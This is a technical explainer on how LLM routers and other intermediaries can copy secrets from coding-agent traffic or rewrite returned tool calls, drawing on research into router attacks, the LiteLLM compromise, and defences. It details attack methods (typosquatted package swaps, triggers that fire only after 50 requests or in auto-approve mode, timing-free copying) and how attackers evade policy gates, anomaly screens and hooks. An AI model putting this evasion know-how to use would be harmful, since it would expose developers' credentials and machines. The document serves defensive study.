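# Detecting secret theft by intermediaries in LLM agent pipelines

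## How an intermediary comes to hold an agent's secrets

An AI agent is a program that sends a task to a large language model, carries out the actions the model specifies, and returns the results, repeating this until the model specifies no further actions. The model usually runs on another company's computers, and the agent's messages often pass through an intermediary on the way, such as a reseller, a hosting company, or a service that offers many models at one address. The intermediary can ordinarily read everything the agent sends, including passwords and access keys the agent picks up from a project's files. A dishonest intermediary can alter the commands that come back to the agent, which leaves a change the user could detect. It can also copy the secrets and forward every message unchanged, so that the service appears to work normally.

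Most of the research concerns one kind of intermediary, the router, which accepts model requests at one address and forwards each to one of several providers. (The word also often refers to software that decides which model suits a query, which is a different job.) *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists reasons for putting a router in front of an agent: key management, lower cost, a fallback when one provider fails, and a single interface to models that otherwise behave differently. People also use routers to reach providers in regions where direct access is restricted or expensive. Routers range from cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock to the open-source LiteLLM and access resold on online marketplaces.

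### One request, step by step

Coding agents show the problem best because they run on a developer's machine with the developer's permissions. Suppose a developer asks one to find out why a program cannot reach its database. The sequence below follows the account of agents and routers in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

1. The agent's software sends the model the developer's instruction, together with a list of tools the model may use, such as reading a file or running a shell command.
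2. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that the agent's software executes. This one asks for the project's settings file. The software opens the file, and the database password is in it.
3. The software adds the file's text to the conversation and sends the conversation back, so that the model can continue.
4. The request travels under TLS, the encryption that also protects web browsing, to the address in the agent's settings. That address belongs to a router. The encrypted connection ends there, and the router decrypts the request.
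5. The router checks the access key it issued to this developer, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's key, opens a second encrypted connection and forwards the request.
6. The provider's answer arrives over the second connection. The router decrypts it, counts the tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill) and relays the answer over the first connection. If the answer contains another tool call, the agent executes it and the loop goes round again.

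An agent can read a password from a file without anyone typing it into a chat window, and the developer may not know that the agent opened the file. The password also passes through the router more than once. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) points out that each new request carries the conversation's accumulated context, including earlier results. A password that the agent read in the first minute can therefore still be sent an hour later.

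Inside the router, all of the following is plain text:

- the developer's prompts, and the standing instructions that the agent's software adds to them
- the contents of every file the agent has read
- the definitions of the agent's tools, and the output of every command it has run, including any environment variables (settings that programs keep in memory, often keys among them) that a command printed
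- the tool calls that the model sends back
- the access key with which the developer signs in to the router

Encryption does not hide the request from the router, because the router is an endpoint of both connections. TLS stops a stranger on the network from reading traffic between the developer and the router, or between the router and the provider, but the router must hold the request in plaintext to do its job. It does not need to break the encryption or trick anyone, since the developer entered its address voluntarily. A stricter check of the router's identity would only confirm that the developer has reached the router they chose. Xie and colleagues call the arrangement a machine-in-the-middle "by design".

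### Rewriting and copying

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) describe *Your Agent Is Mine* as the first systematic study of this weakness, and later work has adopted their two classes of attack.

In tool-call rewriting (AC-1), the router changes a tool call after the model has produced it and before the agent receives it. In a harmless case, the model asks the agent to list the files in a folder named `src`, the router changes the name to `docs`, and the agent lists `docs`. The altered call names the right tool in the right format, and the agent has no original to compare it with. If the router instead changes the address of an installer, the edit puts an attacker's program on the developer's machine.

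In passive copying, labelled AC-2, the router forwards the traffic unchanged and keeps a copy of any secrets it finds. For example, if the settings file contains the password `blue-teapot-17`, the router forwards the full request and also saves that line to its own disk. This does not change the model's answer.

Liu and colleagues add two refinements to rewriting. In dependency-targeted injection (AC-1.a), the router changes the name of a software package in an install command, for example from `requests` to `reqeusts`, a name the attacker has already registered. The command still fetches from the normal public registry, so a filter that checks only web addresses lets it through. In conditional delivery (AC-1.b), the router behaves normally until a trigger occurs. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a close reading of the full paper, lists the paper's five families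 of trigger: a tool name, a keyword, a sign of the user's identity, a time window, or a request count. One router the researchers found in the wild behaved normally until it had handled 50 requests, more than most people would send when testing it.

To test whether agents would notice the attacks, the researchers built a router that carried out all four and connected it to four publicly available agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the frameworks checked that a response matched what the provider had sent. The rewritten call reached the agent in a valid form in every AC-1 trial and in 99.6% of the package-name trials. These figures measure only delivery. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the command from running, and the researchers did not measure how often that would happen.

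### A chain of hops

In practice, routers buy access from other routers, and each intermediary in such a chain is called a hop. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace. The reseller gets its access from a larger aggregator, which goes through OpenRouter, a well-known commercial router. OpenRouter then passes the request to a company that hosts the model.

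| Hop | Access key that arrives with the request | What the developer knows about the hop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Taobao reseller | The key it sold to the developer | Its address, which the developer configured |
| 2. Aggregator | The key it issued to the reseller | Nothing |
| 3. OpenRouter | The aggregator's key | Nothing |
| 4. Hosting company | OpenRouter's key | At most a model name in the reply, which any earlier hop could have altered |

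Each hop replaces the access key with one of its own, so the key the developer bought goes no further than the reseller. But all four hops can read the body of the request, including the settings file with the database password in it, and the developer chose only the first hop. One malicious hop anywhere compromises the path, and honest hops further along cannot tell that the request or reply has passed through it.

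### Operators who read the traffic

The most direct way for an intermediary to get an agent's secrets is for its operator to steal them, and such operators can attract plenty of customers by selling cut-price model access. Tom's Hardware has reported that Chinese grey-market sellers offer access to Anthropic's Claude at 90 percent off through proxy networks that harvest user data. It compares this to Samsung engineers pasting confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023, except that a grey-market proxy lacks even the basic terms of service that a large provider has.

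Okta, an identity-security company, found that a configuration mistake at a discount service named Poison Claude had publicly exposed its user count, which showed 881 registered users, 872 of them active. Those numbers are evidence of demand, but neither they nor a low price can establish what the service's operators kept. Better evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who sent planted Amazon cloud keys through routers and later saw someone use keys that had passed through 17 of the 400 free ones.

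### Router software that an attacker has broken into

An honest operator can lose the same secrets if its software is insecure. The best-documented case is LiteLLM, an open-source router that companies run themselves and many other AI tools include as a component. It has 97 million downloads a month, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*.

On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two doctored versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code appears to have searched the machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to servers. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

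Accounts of how the attacker managed this differ. Crosley notes that Liu and colleagues attribute it to dependency confusion, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* gives the same explanation. In this kind of attack, the attacker publishes a package under the same name as one that a company uses internally, and the company's installer fetches the attacker's package from the public registry by mistake.

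Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give a different account in *Security Townhall Updates*. They trace the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically whenever LiteLLM built a release. The build system did not pin Trivy to a particular version, so it ran one that an attacker had compromised. The scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials, which were stored in environment variables in the same system, and the attacker used them to upload the doctored versions directly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the break-in to an access token exposed through Trivy, and JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* gives the same cause. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) places the event in a campaign that began with the compromise of Trivy on 19 March.

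The cause was a stolen publishing token. Dholakia and Jaff present this as their current understanding, but PyPI, which received the uploads, states it without reservation. Dependency confusion fits the facts badly, because the infected releases were releases of LiteLLM itself, in its usual place on the registry, and not an impostor using another package's name.

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's timeline gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads in that time. The download count overstates the number of victims because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. PyPI's duration is probably more reliable, since PyPI did the quarantining, and LiteLLM's own advice covers anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC without specifying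 a version. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the router, was unaffected because it installs fixed versions of its packages.

According to LiteLLM, the infected code searched the machine for stored secrets and stole them. Liu and colleagues treat the incident as large-scale tool-call rewriting, because whoever controls a router's code controls every tool call that passes through it. The attacker did have that power on any router that ran the infected code, but the behaviour LiteLLM describes is closer to copying. It also extended beyond the router's traffic to keys that no agent had ever sent.

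Researchers have since reported a series of flaws in LiteLLM that could give unauthorized people access to its operator's keys. A router of this kind stores keys for every provider it serves. Four of the flaws are described below, based on Cybernews, Crosley, SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* and two entries in the OSV database of software vulnerabilities, *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) and *CVE-2026-84377* (2026).

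| Flaw | Who could use it | What it exposed | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | A user with the lowest level of access | Server files and administrator accounts; the user could also run code on the router | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Anyone who could connect to the router, without logging in | Database tables with API keys and provider credentials | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any user with a valid router key | Provider keys | 1.83.9 |
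| CVE-2026-84377 | Any user with a valid router key | Provider keys and other configured secrets | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 |

The last two work alike. A user could put their own destination in a request, and the router would send the request there with the operator's provider key attached. LiteLLM checked for this using a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete.

The security firm Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit CVE-2026-42208 36 hours after the flaw appeared in GitHub's public advisory database. Whoever made them already knew which three tables to target. Sysdig called this "not a confirmed compromise", and nobody has reported abuse of keys taken this way. The UAE Cyber Security Council has since warned that attackers are actively exploiting the flaw, but the warning doesn't establish what they obtained.

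Although provider keys belong to the router's operator, these flaws also put developers at risk if the attacker can go on to run code on the router. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* describes a further series of flaws that someone with an ordinary developer or contractor account could exploit. According to Obsidian, the security company that found them, the attacker could also steal every prompt and response that the router handles. This gives the attacker the same access to that data as a dishonest operator, and the real operator may not know about it.

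### Routers that forward to a bad hop

In the remaining case, the router's operator doesn't intend to steal secrets and its software is sound, but it forwards its traffic to an untrustworthy party. Liu and colleagues ran two decoy studies to see how easily this happens.

In the first, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI access keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators trade access. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens from GPT-5.4, then a current OpenAI model, and to run more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several different credentials. The researchers could see this traffic because they owned the account behind the key, and a criminal who planted a key on the same forums could presumably have done the same. The researchers say they cannot always tell from the provider's logs whether a router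 operator picked up the key and put paying customers on it, or people with no connection to routers used it themselves.

The second study used servers as bait. The team set up relays, which are small routers that pass requests to a model, and deliberately left them poorly protected. One set, across 20 domains, ran vulnerable software, and another, across 20 internet addresses, had weak passwords. Many people look for servers like these. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, logged 91,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026, some of them aimed at misconfigured proxies, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses, though much of that was probably routine scanning. Eventually the decoys became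 working parts of other people's supply chains, and real users' agents began to send requests through them.

About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoy in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The traffic contained 99 distinct credentials. The decoy could have inserted shell commands in all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the user had turned on automatic approval, often called YOLO mode, in which the agent executes each tool call without asking. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled fingerprints of the traffic. Another owner of the same relays could have kept the credentials and, in those 401 sessions, run commands without the user's confirmation.

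The researchers made their relays easy to find and misuse, so these figures don't measure the share of all agent traffic that reaches such relays. The upstream operators were not entirely innocent either, since anyone who resells access through a relay they broke into is stealing from its owner, whatever they intend towards their own customers. The study does show that ordinary agent sessions containing live credentials reach a machine that their users never chose and probably never heard of.

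Security Arsenal describes a smaller case of the same thing, from a SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry. A researcher set up a honeypot, a fake model server open to the internet. Scanners found it, labeled it with the names of sought-after models, and listed it in directories of "free" model access. Soon a real coding agent connected and sent its conversation history, file listings and working folder paths from the developer's machine, and a full list of the tools it could run there. The honeypot's operator sent no tool calls back.

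## Why copying leaves nothing for the client to see

Suppose two routers run the same software on the same kind of machine, and both forward every request and reply unchanged. One also saves each request to a second disk. A developer's agent sends each router a settings file containing the database password, gets the same quality of answer from both, and waits about as long for each. The only difference is a file on a disk that the developer can't inspect.

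Liu and colleagues write, in a line Crosley quotes, that "clients cannot observe router-side retention." Xie and colleagues also accept that client-side tools which examine only the delivered responses "cannot protect secrets on the request path". The formula below, which does not come from either paper, expresses their point using a standard result from statistics.

### A limit on every detector

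The client's view, V, is everything the user's side can observe of an exchange: what it sent, what came back, and when. V varies between runs even when nothing is wrong, because a model can answer the same question in different words and networks are sometimes slow. So V has one probability distribution when the router is honest and one when the router copies, and the two may be identical.

Let D be any detector that takes V and either flags the router or doesn't. D could be a list of forbidden commands, a statistical test, or a second language model that reads the transcript. Its advantage is the gap between how often it flags a copying router and how often it flags an honest one:

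|P(D flags | copying) − P(D flags | honest)| ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of V. It is the largest difference between the copying router and the honest one in the probability of any event the client could observe, such as "the reply took more than two seconds" or "the reply contained a shell command". The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the routers never produce the same view.

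The bound holds because D's answer depends only on V. "D flagged the router" is therefore one of those events, and the difference in its probability can't exceed the largest difference among them. Adding randomness to D doesn't help, because a randomized detector is an average of deterministic ones.

Suppose the client can observe only whether a reply is fast or slow. The honest router is slow 30% of the time and the copying router 32%. The distance is 0.02, so a detector that uses only this observation can flag the copying router at most two percentage points more often than the honest one. If a coin toss decides which router sends a reply, a client who sees that one reply can guess the router correctly at most 51% of the time.

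A competent thief can make the distance much smaller than that. The router forwards the request first, and a separate process copies it afterwards. The messages stay the same, and the timing hardly changes. The distance is near zero rather than exactly zero because the two processes might compete for the processor. D then flags the thief and an honest router at rates that differ by at most this distance.

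Anomaly screening scores returned tool calls by how unusual they look. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it flagged 89.0% of plainly rewritten calls and 6.7% of harmless ones. A router that only copies returns harmless calls, so out of 1,000 similar calls, the screen would flag about 67 whether the router was honest or stealing. Those flags don't detect theft, because an honest router would get just as many. Stricter settings lower the flag rate for both routers together. A flag also doesn't change the odds that a router is dishonest: if 17 in 400 routers steal keys, then 17 in 400 of the flagged ones do too.

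Honest operators also cannot prove through good service that they discard what they read. Xie and colleagues say that operators who offer no attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running, remain "indistinguishable from plaintext routers".

### Delay from careless copying

A less competent thief might write each request to a slow disk before forwarding it, or search for passwords while the client waits. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing leaks in model servers, divides the wait for a streamed reply into the time before the first token, which is mostly spent queueing and processing the prompt, and the gaps between later tokens. A router that saves the request before forwarding it would delay the first token, and one that searches each piece of the reply before passing it on would lengthen the gaps.

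There seem to be no published timings of a router that only copies, but researchers have timed routers that do more. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a relay that changes a command and then sends the altered draft back to the model to make the surrounding text read naturally. This takes an extra model call, yet 74% of the added delay fell within the normal variation of honest relay traffic. The paper also reports that the median model call took nearly 18 seconds. Xie and colleagues built a sealed router that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic inside protected hardware, which adds about six milliseconds per request. Copying a request in memory is less work than either of these.

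*KeyPooling* (2026) includes a more direct test of how well timing works through relays. Model providers often save time by keeping the results of processing a prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way. *InputSnatch* (2024) found clear timing differences from this reuse on a locally installed model. *KeyPooling* looked for the difference in 380 requests sent through relays, 151 of which had benefited from reuse. Timing separated the two groups with a score of 0.518, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the score counted a difference in either direction as a success, chance alone would tend to put it slightly above 0.5.

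That's a poor result for an effect that should be larger than the delay added by copying, but it isn't conclusive, and a better experiment might get a stronger one. The replies were not streamed, so the data doesn't include time to first token, where the effect should be easiest to find, and none of *KeyPooling*'s main claims depend on timing.

A patient client could also detect a small delay by timing many requests. Suppose copying adds six milliseconds to response times that have a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds. By a standard calculation, the client would need to send about 31,000 requests to each of two routers to catch the slower one 80% of the time while wrongly flagging an honest one 5% of the time.

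But the client knows only how long this router takes, and can't tell how long it would take if its operator stopped keeping copies. A slow reply could come from a busy server, a longer route, an extra hop, or the token counting that routers do for billing. An honest operator who saves requests for debugging would cause the same delay as a thief. And a thief who learns of the timing test can, with almost no effort, switch to forwarding requests first and saving them later.

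Stored text can leave a much clearer trace if the intermediary uses it to answer later requests. *InputSnatch* also tested GPTCache, software that saves earlier answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough. Those saved answers came back with negligible delay. A client that asks a question twice and gets the second answer almost at once has good evidence that something along the path stored the first. However, honest operators also cache answers to save money. A thief who wants the database password doesn't need to reuse it in later answers, and so need not leave this trace.

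### Fingerprints and reputation

A router's error messages, headers and login page can show which software it runs. This helps identify versions with known flaws, but is little help in detecting copying, because honest and dishonest operators use the same programs. Crosley notes that two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api, account for most of the 400 free routers that Liu and colleagues tested. Luo and colleagues, who ran both their attack and their defence on new-api, count 9,100 forks of it, which are separate copies of the code that their owners can change. An operator could add a few lines that save every request without changing the login page.

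The formula compares a router with a copying version of itself, so it doesn't rule out guesses based on other facts, such as who runs the service or what it costs. Those guesses can be reasonable, but the available data supports them only weakly. Seventeen of the 400 free routers used a planted key, and none of the 28 paid ones did. But if paid routers used planted keys at the same rate as free ones, a sample of 28 would still include none that did about 30% of the time.

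### Thieves who also rewrite

A router that alters replies changes V, so the distance rises above zero and detection becomes possible. Luo and colleagues used a statistical test of whether replies come from the expected model. It rejected 54.2% of the runs in which their relay had rewritten a command and had the model polish the result. The polishing also roughly doubled token use on the affected turns, which a client that keeps its own count could notice.

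A client that catches a router rewriting commands should assume that the router has also kept its passwords, and replace them. That assumption is an inference about the router's operator, since the detector found only the rewriting. A router that never rewrites commands may still steal passwords. Only eight of the free routers rewrote tool calls, while 17 used planted keys. Even if all eight were among the 17, at least nine routers linked to stolen keys returned no rewritten calls that the researchers could find. Some of those nine may have had triggers that the tests didn't set off, but an ordinary client would have missed them too.

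Rewriting a reply also takes effort to hide. Luo and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes what the agent executes while everything the developer can inspect afterwards still looks much the same. Their relay needs the extra model call to get close to that. Copying a secret keeps what the developer can inspect looking the same without any extra work. Luo and colleagues describe the leak of secrets as real but do not evaluate it, because their defence against altered replies does not address it.

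### Identity checks and test requests

Certificate pinning makes a client accept only a particular certificate, and mutual TLS makes both sides prove their identities. Both protect against impostors, but a genuine router passes either check whether or not it keeps copies.

Repeated test requests run into the same problem. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) audits relays by sending the same questions to a relay and to the provider's official service, then comparing the answers, token counts and charges. This can expose a relay that swaps in a cheaper model or overcharges. The audit leaves retention out of its scope because "a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers."

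More tests help a client detect rewriting. The router that behaved normally for its first 50 requests would pass a test of ten requests but might fail a test of 60. Copying stays invisible however many requests the client sends. If copying changes none of the exchanges in V, the formula gives a distance of zero whether V contains one exchange or 10,000.

### Ways round the limit

The argument assumes that the secret is in the request, that the detector uses nothing beyond V, and that the intermediary can read what it forwards. If a defender changes any one of these conditions, the conclusion no longer follows.

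The simplest change is to keep the secret out of the request. Software on the developer's machine can remove the database password before the agent's message leaves, or the developer can keep the agent from reading the settings file. The router may still save everything it receives, but the saved copy doesn't contain the password. This works against every hop and requires no cooperation from the router or the provider. It doesn't protect secrets the software fails to recognise, or the source code and instructions the model needs.

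Another approach is to look for evidence outside the exchange. A thief who copies a cloud key will probably try to use it, and the attempt will appear in the cloud company's records, which the key's owner can read. If the key was planted and has no legitimate use, such an attempt should almost never occur when the path is honest and may well occur when it is dishonest. Adding those records to V can therefore make the distance large. However, the records only show attempts to use the key, so they stay empty if the thief waits a year or wanted only the source code.

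Finally, the developer can stop the intermediary from reading requests. The simplest way is to connect directly to the model provider, without a router. Developers who need a router can encrypt each request so that only the provider, or an enclave whose code they have verified, can decrypt it. A dishonest operator can then copy the request but can't read it. Encryption requires the provider or the router's operator to install something new. When an enclave is used, Xie and colleagues make the client verify it before sending anything, because a router that fails a later check already has any password in the request.

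## Filters and monitors on returned tool calls

A router that rewrites a tool call has to send the altered version to the client, which can inspect it before running anything. Researchers have tested several controls that do this. A simple filter blocked every altered command in one test, while a similar filter blocked about a third of them in another, mostly because the two tests counted different things as attacks.

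### How many routers rewrite

Liu and colleagues looked for rewritten tool calls on 428 routers, 28 paid and 400 free. According to Crosley, for each router they opened an account, connected a coding agent inside a sandbox (an isolated environment where a harmful command can do no real damage), and gave the agent a random selection of tasks, some their own and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line exercises. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate analysis agent then sorted the suspicious runs into harmless rewriting, potentially malicious and confirmed malicious.

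A router counted only if it had turned a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. Routers often convert replies from one provider's format to another's, and such harmless changes did not count. Nine routers met this definition, one paid and eight free.

That is 2.1% of the sample (2.0% of the free routers and 3.6% of the paid ones). The paid figure comes from a single router, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%, so the data are too limited to show whether paying for access makes rewriting more or less likely.

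The rates also come from one particular market. The researchers bought the paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted storefronts and collected the free ones from public communities. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, calls this a convenience sample from the population most likely to be problematic. The study did not cover enterprise or invitation-only services. The 2.1% rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the risk to a company that runs its own gateway or a developer who uses a well-known commercial router.

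*What the Middleman Delivers* looked for injected content on 20 relays from a different market, with English-language sites and payment by card or PayPal. The researchers scheduled 50 ordinary coding and setup requests for each model they tested on each relay. An automatic screen flagged misspelled package names, unexpected domains, risky commands and encoded text, and the researchers read each flagged item in context. They confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses.

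This is less reassuring than the number of responses suggests, because they came from only 20 relays. If 2.1% of relays rewrote commands, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. The researchers also sent isolated requests and never executed the responses. They say they could have missed changes that depend on longer conversations, credentials or tool execution.

The researchers did find a simpler violation, in which four relays returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly disabled tools. None did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, and they do not accuse anyone of malice. A client can catch this violation by refusing any tool call in the reply to a request that disabled tools, without having to judge whether the call looks dangerous. This rule covers little of an agent's work, though, since an agent needs its tools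 for most requests.

### What a short audit can miss

Two of the eight free routers rewrote commands only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for its first 50 requests. The other rewrote them only when the session appeared to be in YOLO mode (automatic approval) and the project was written in Rust or Go. An auditor who approved each command by hand, or who tested with a Python project, could have sent this second router thousands of requests without receiving an altered command.

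Random testing is slow to find a rare trigger. If a trigger matches 1% of the tasks an auditor might choose, and the auditor chooses at random, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is still about 60% after 50 tests, and it takes 299 tests to bring it below 5%. If the trigger is a particular customer's identity or a date next month, the auditor's tests never match it, no matter how many they run.

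Liu and colleagues conclude that "no fixed-length client test can guarantee that the router is benign." They say the routers they tested may have had further conditions that their own probes did not meet, so their count of nine is best read as a minimum.

An audit that catches a router rewriting commands is strong evidence against it, but passing an audit is only weak evidence that the router is safe, because the audit may not have triggered the rewriting. A control that checks every call during normal use doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger, so it has a chance to stop an altered call whether it arrives on the first request or the 51st.

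### The policy gate

The policy gate is the simplest of the three controls of this kind that Liu and colleagues tested. It reads the shell command in a returned tool call and finds the web domains from which the command would download and the packages it would install. It compares these with two lists of approved names that the user keeps, and blocks the command if any name is missing. A gate should also "fail closed" by blocking any command it can't interpret.

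A domain list misses the swap of `requests` for `reqeusts` described earlier because both packages come from PyPI. The gate therefore also checks the package list, and blocks `reqeusts` because it isn't approved.

Crosley noticed that the paper describes the gate inconsistently. One section describes a gate that checks only domains and presents the package swap as a way to beat it, but the gate in the experiments had both a domain list and a package list. Anyone who builds a domain-only gate shouldn't expect the published results.

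Those results came from commands that the researchers generated with scripts: 1,000 harmless ones, 500 rewritten ones and 500 with a swapped package. The gate blocked all 1,000 attacks. It also blocked ten harmless commands, a false-positive rate of 1.0%. All ten downloaded installers from mirrors (alternative download sites) that weren't on the list. A user can fix this by adding the mirrors, but each added domain gives an attacker another approved place where they might manage to put a file.

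The researchers then tried an attacker who knew about the gate and kept the harmful part of the attack within what the lists allowed. The gate failed on every sample because it checks where a program comes from and what it is called, but cannot check what the program does.

The gate scored 100% against an attacker who ignored it but 0% against one who planned for it. Its performance in practice would depend on how many dishonest routers plan for it, which nobody has measured. Liu and colleagues still call it "the strongest immediately deployable control", while describing it as a coarse filter for obvious cases. That seems fair, since the gate takes few resources to run and forces an attacker to do more work.

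It is also easy to install badly. Claude Code lets users add hooks, small programs that run at set points in the agent's work. The gate has to be a PreToolUse hook, which runs before the tool call, because a PostToolUse hook would inspect the command after it had done its damage. Crosley points out two ways in which even the right hook can fail quietly:

- A hook can block a call by ending with exit code 2, but most other error codes don't block anything, and neither does a timeout. If the hook crashes, the call goes on to the normal permission check, and in an auto-approved session it simply runs.
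- A mistyped file path in the settings leaves the gate switched off without a warning. Crosley recommends checking that the hook really ran on the first call.

### Anomaly screening

Unlike a policy gate, anomaly screening doesn't need lists that somebody has to maintain. It combines features of the returned call, such as risky shell patterns and the entropy of the arguments, into a score, and flags the call for review if the score passes a threshold. It has no access to the call that the model originally produced, so it compares each returned call with harmless calls in general.

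Entropy measures how unpredictable a string of characters is. A long run of random-looking characters, such as encoded data, has higher entropy than ordinary words. Measuring entropy can help find a command that hides its contents, but it's little use against a swapped package name. `requests` and `reqeusts` contain exactly the same letters, so a calculation based on letter frequencies gives 2.5 bits per character for both.

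At the setting that caught 89.0% of plain rewrites and flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, the screen caught only 50.0% of package swaps and 50.9% of conditional attacks. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of plain rewrites and almost no package swaps.

Altered calls are probably rare, so with a false-positive rate of 6.7%, most flags are likely to be false alarms. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool calls, and a router has altered 10 of them. The screen flags about 9 of the altered calls (89.0%) and about 669 of the other 9,990 (6.7%). Only about 1.3% of the 678 flagged calls are real attacks.

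In general, if *p* is the share of calls that a router has altered, *r* the share of altered calls that the control flags, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With the same 10 altered calls, the formula gives these results:

| Control | Altered calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
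| Anomaly screening, 6.7% false positives | about 9 | 669 | 1.3% |
| Anomaly screening, 1% false positives | about 4 | 100 | 4.2% |
| Policy gate, attacker unaware of it | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

The rate of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, but precision stays low over a wide range of rates. At the 6.7% setting, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the router has altered more than 7% of all calls. A router that behaves normally for 50 requests and then changes one command has an alteration rate well below that.

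Reviewing the 678 flagged calls at 30 seconds each would take a person more than five and a half hours, and the reviewer wouldn't have the model's original calls to compare them with. The gate's false alarms are easier to handle because each one names a domain or package that the user can look up and permanently approve. Liu and colleagues consider screening useful for deciding what to review first, but weaker than the gate.

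A careful attacker can also make a rewritten call look ordinary. Luo and colleagues report that detectors that inspect content found only 30% of altered calls on coding tasks. They argue that inspecting content is the wrong test, since a normal-looking command may still not be the one the model produced.

### The append-only log

The last of the three controls that Liu and colleagues tested only records traffic. It is a log to which software can add entries but can't change old ones. Each entry records the request, the response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection, and a hash of the raw response (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text). An entry takes about 1.26 KB, so 10,000 entries take less than 13 MB. Entries from long agent sessions would probably be larger, because each request repeats the conversation so far.

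The log is useful only for later investigation. If a developer learns in June that a router was dishonest in May, they can use the log to find which sessions went through it and which commands came back. An investigator could also look for a pattern that was invisible at the time, such as odd install commands that begin only after the 50th request. The hash can confirm that nobody has changed the saved response since it arrived, but proving that the response was genuine when it arrived would take a signature from the model provider.

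The log also helps somewhat after passive copying. It can show that the database password passed through the router, so the developer knows to replace it, although no entry will reveal that the router kept a copy.

For the same reason, a log that saves every request in full becomes a second collection of the developer's secrets. Crosley recommends removing secrets from requests before logging them and storing the log where the router can't reach it. The software that removes a secret should leave a label in its place, such as "production database password", so the developer knows which secret to replace. The log should also be on a different machine from the agent, since a rewritten command that runs with the developer's permissions might be able to delete it.

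### Tests on whole agents

Liu and colleagues tested their controls on isolated commands. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tests what complete coding agents do when a router alters their instructions. Its test system, SIDEL, records an agent's normal session on a real bug from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of software problems from GitHub. It then replays the session with the same model replies but inserts a malicious tool call at one randomly chosen point. Reusing the replies removes most of the natural variation between runs, so the researchers can attribute a new action to the inserted call with some confidence.

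They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand. A quarter run hostile code, a quarter add bugs to the project, a quarter steal private data, and a quarter tamper with the software that the project depends on. The researchers tried each call on three bugs, which gives 1,200 runs for every configuration. They also varied how well the router hid the change:

- Level 1 replaces the model's reply with the malicious call.
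- Level 2 keeps the reply and adds the malicious call to it.
- Level 3 also rewrites the explanation around the call so that the two agree.
- Level 4 has a model generate the whole reply afresh, with the malicious call worked in.

The main measure is the defence success rate, the share of the 1,200 malicious calls that were stopped before they ran. It was 0% at every level for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

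That result was almost inevitable, because the researchers had set all four agents to run everything without asking. The defence success rate was still 0% in a second, more informative experiment, which covered ten of the agents' own permission settings. Some of these settings restrict the agent to planning or have a model review its actions automatically.

According to the paper, Claude Code's plan mode failed because its read-only restriction is an instruction to the model and has no effect on a call that a router adds after the model has finished. Automatic review failed because the review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with the answers.

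However, the researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, because they wanted to measure automated behaviour. The 0% therefore doesn't measure how often a developer who reads each command would stop a bad one.

An agent can fix a bug and run an attacker's command in the same session, so a developer who checks only whether the bug was fixed will have little evidence of the attack. In a comparison of four underlying models, inserting a malicious call lowered the rate of successful fixes by 0.91 percentage points for two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points for Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus.

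### Whitelists and model review

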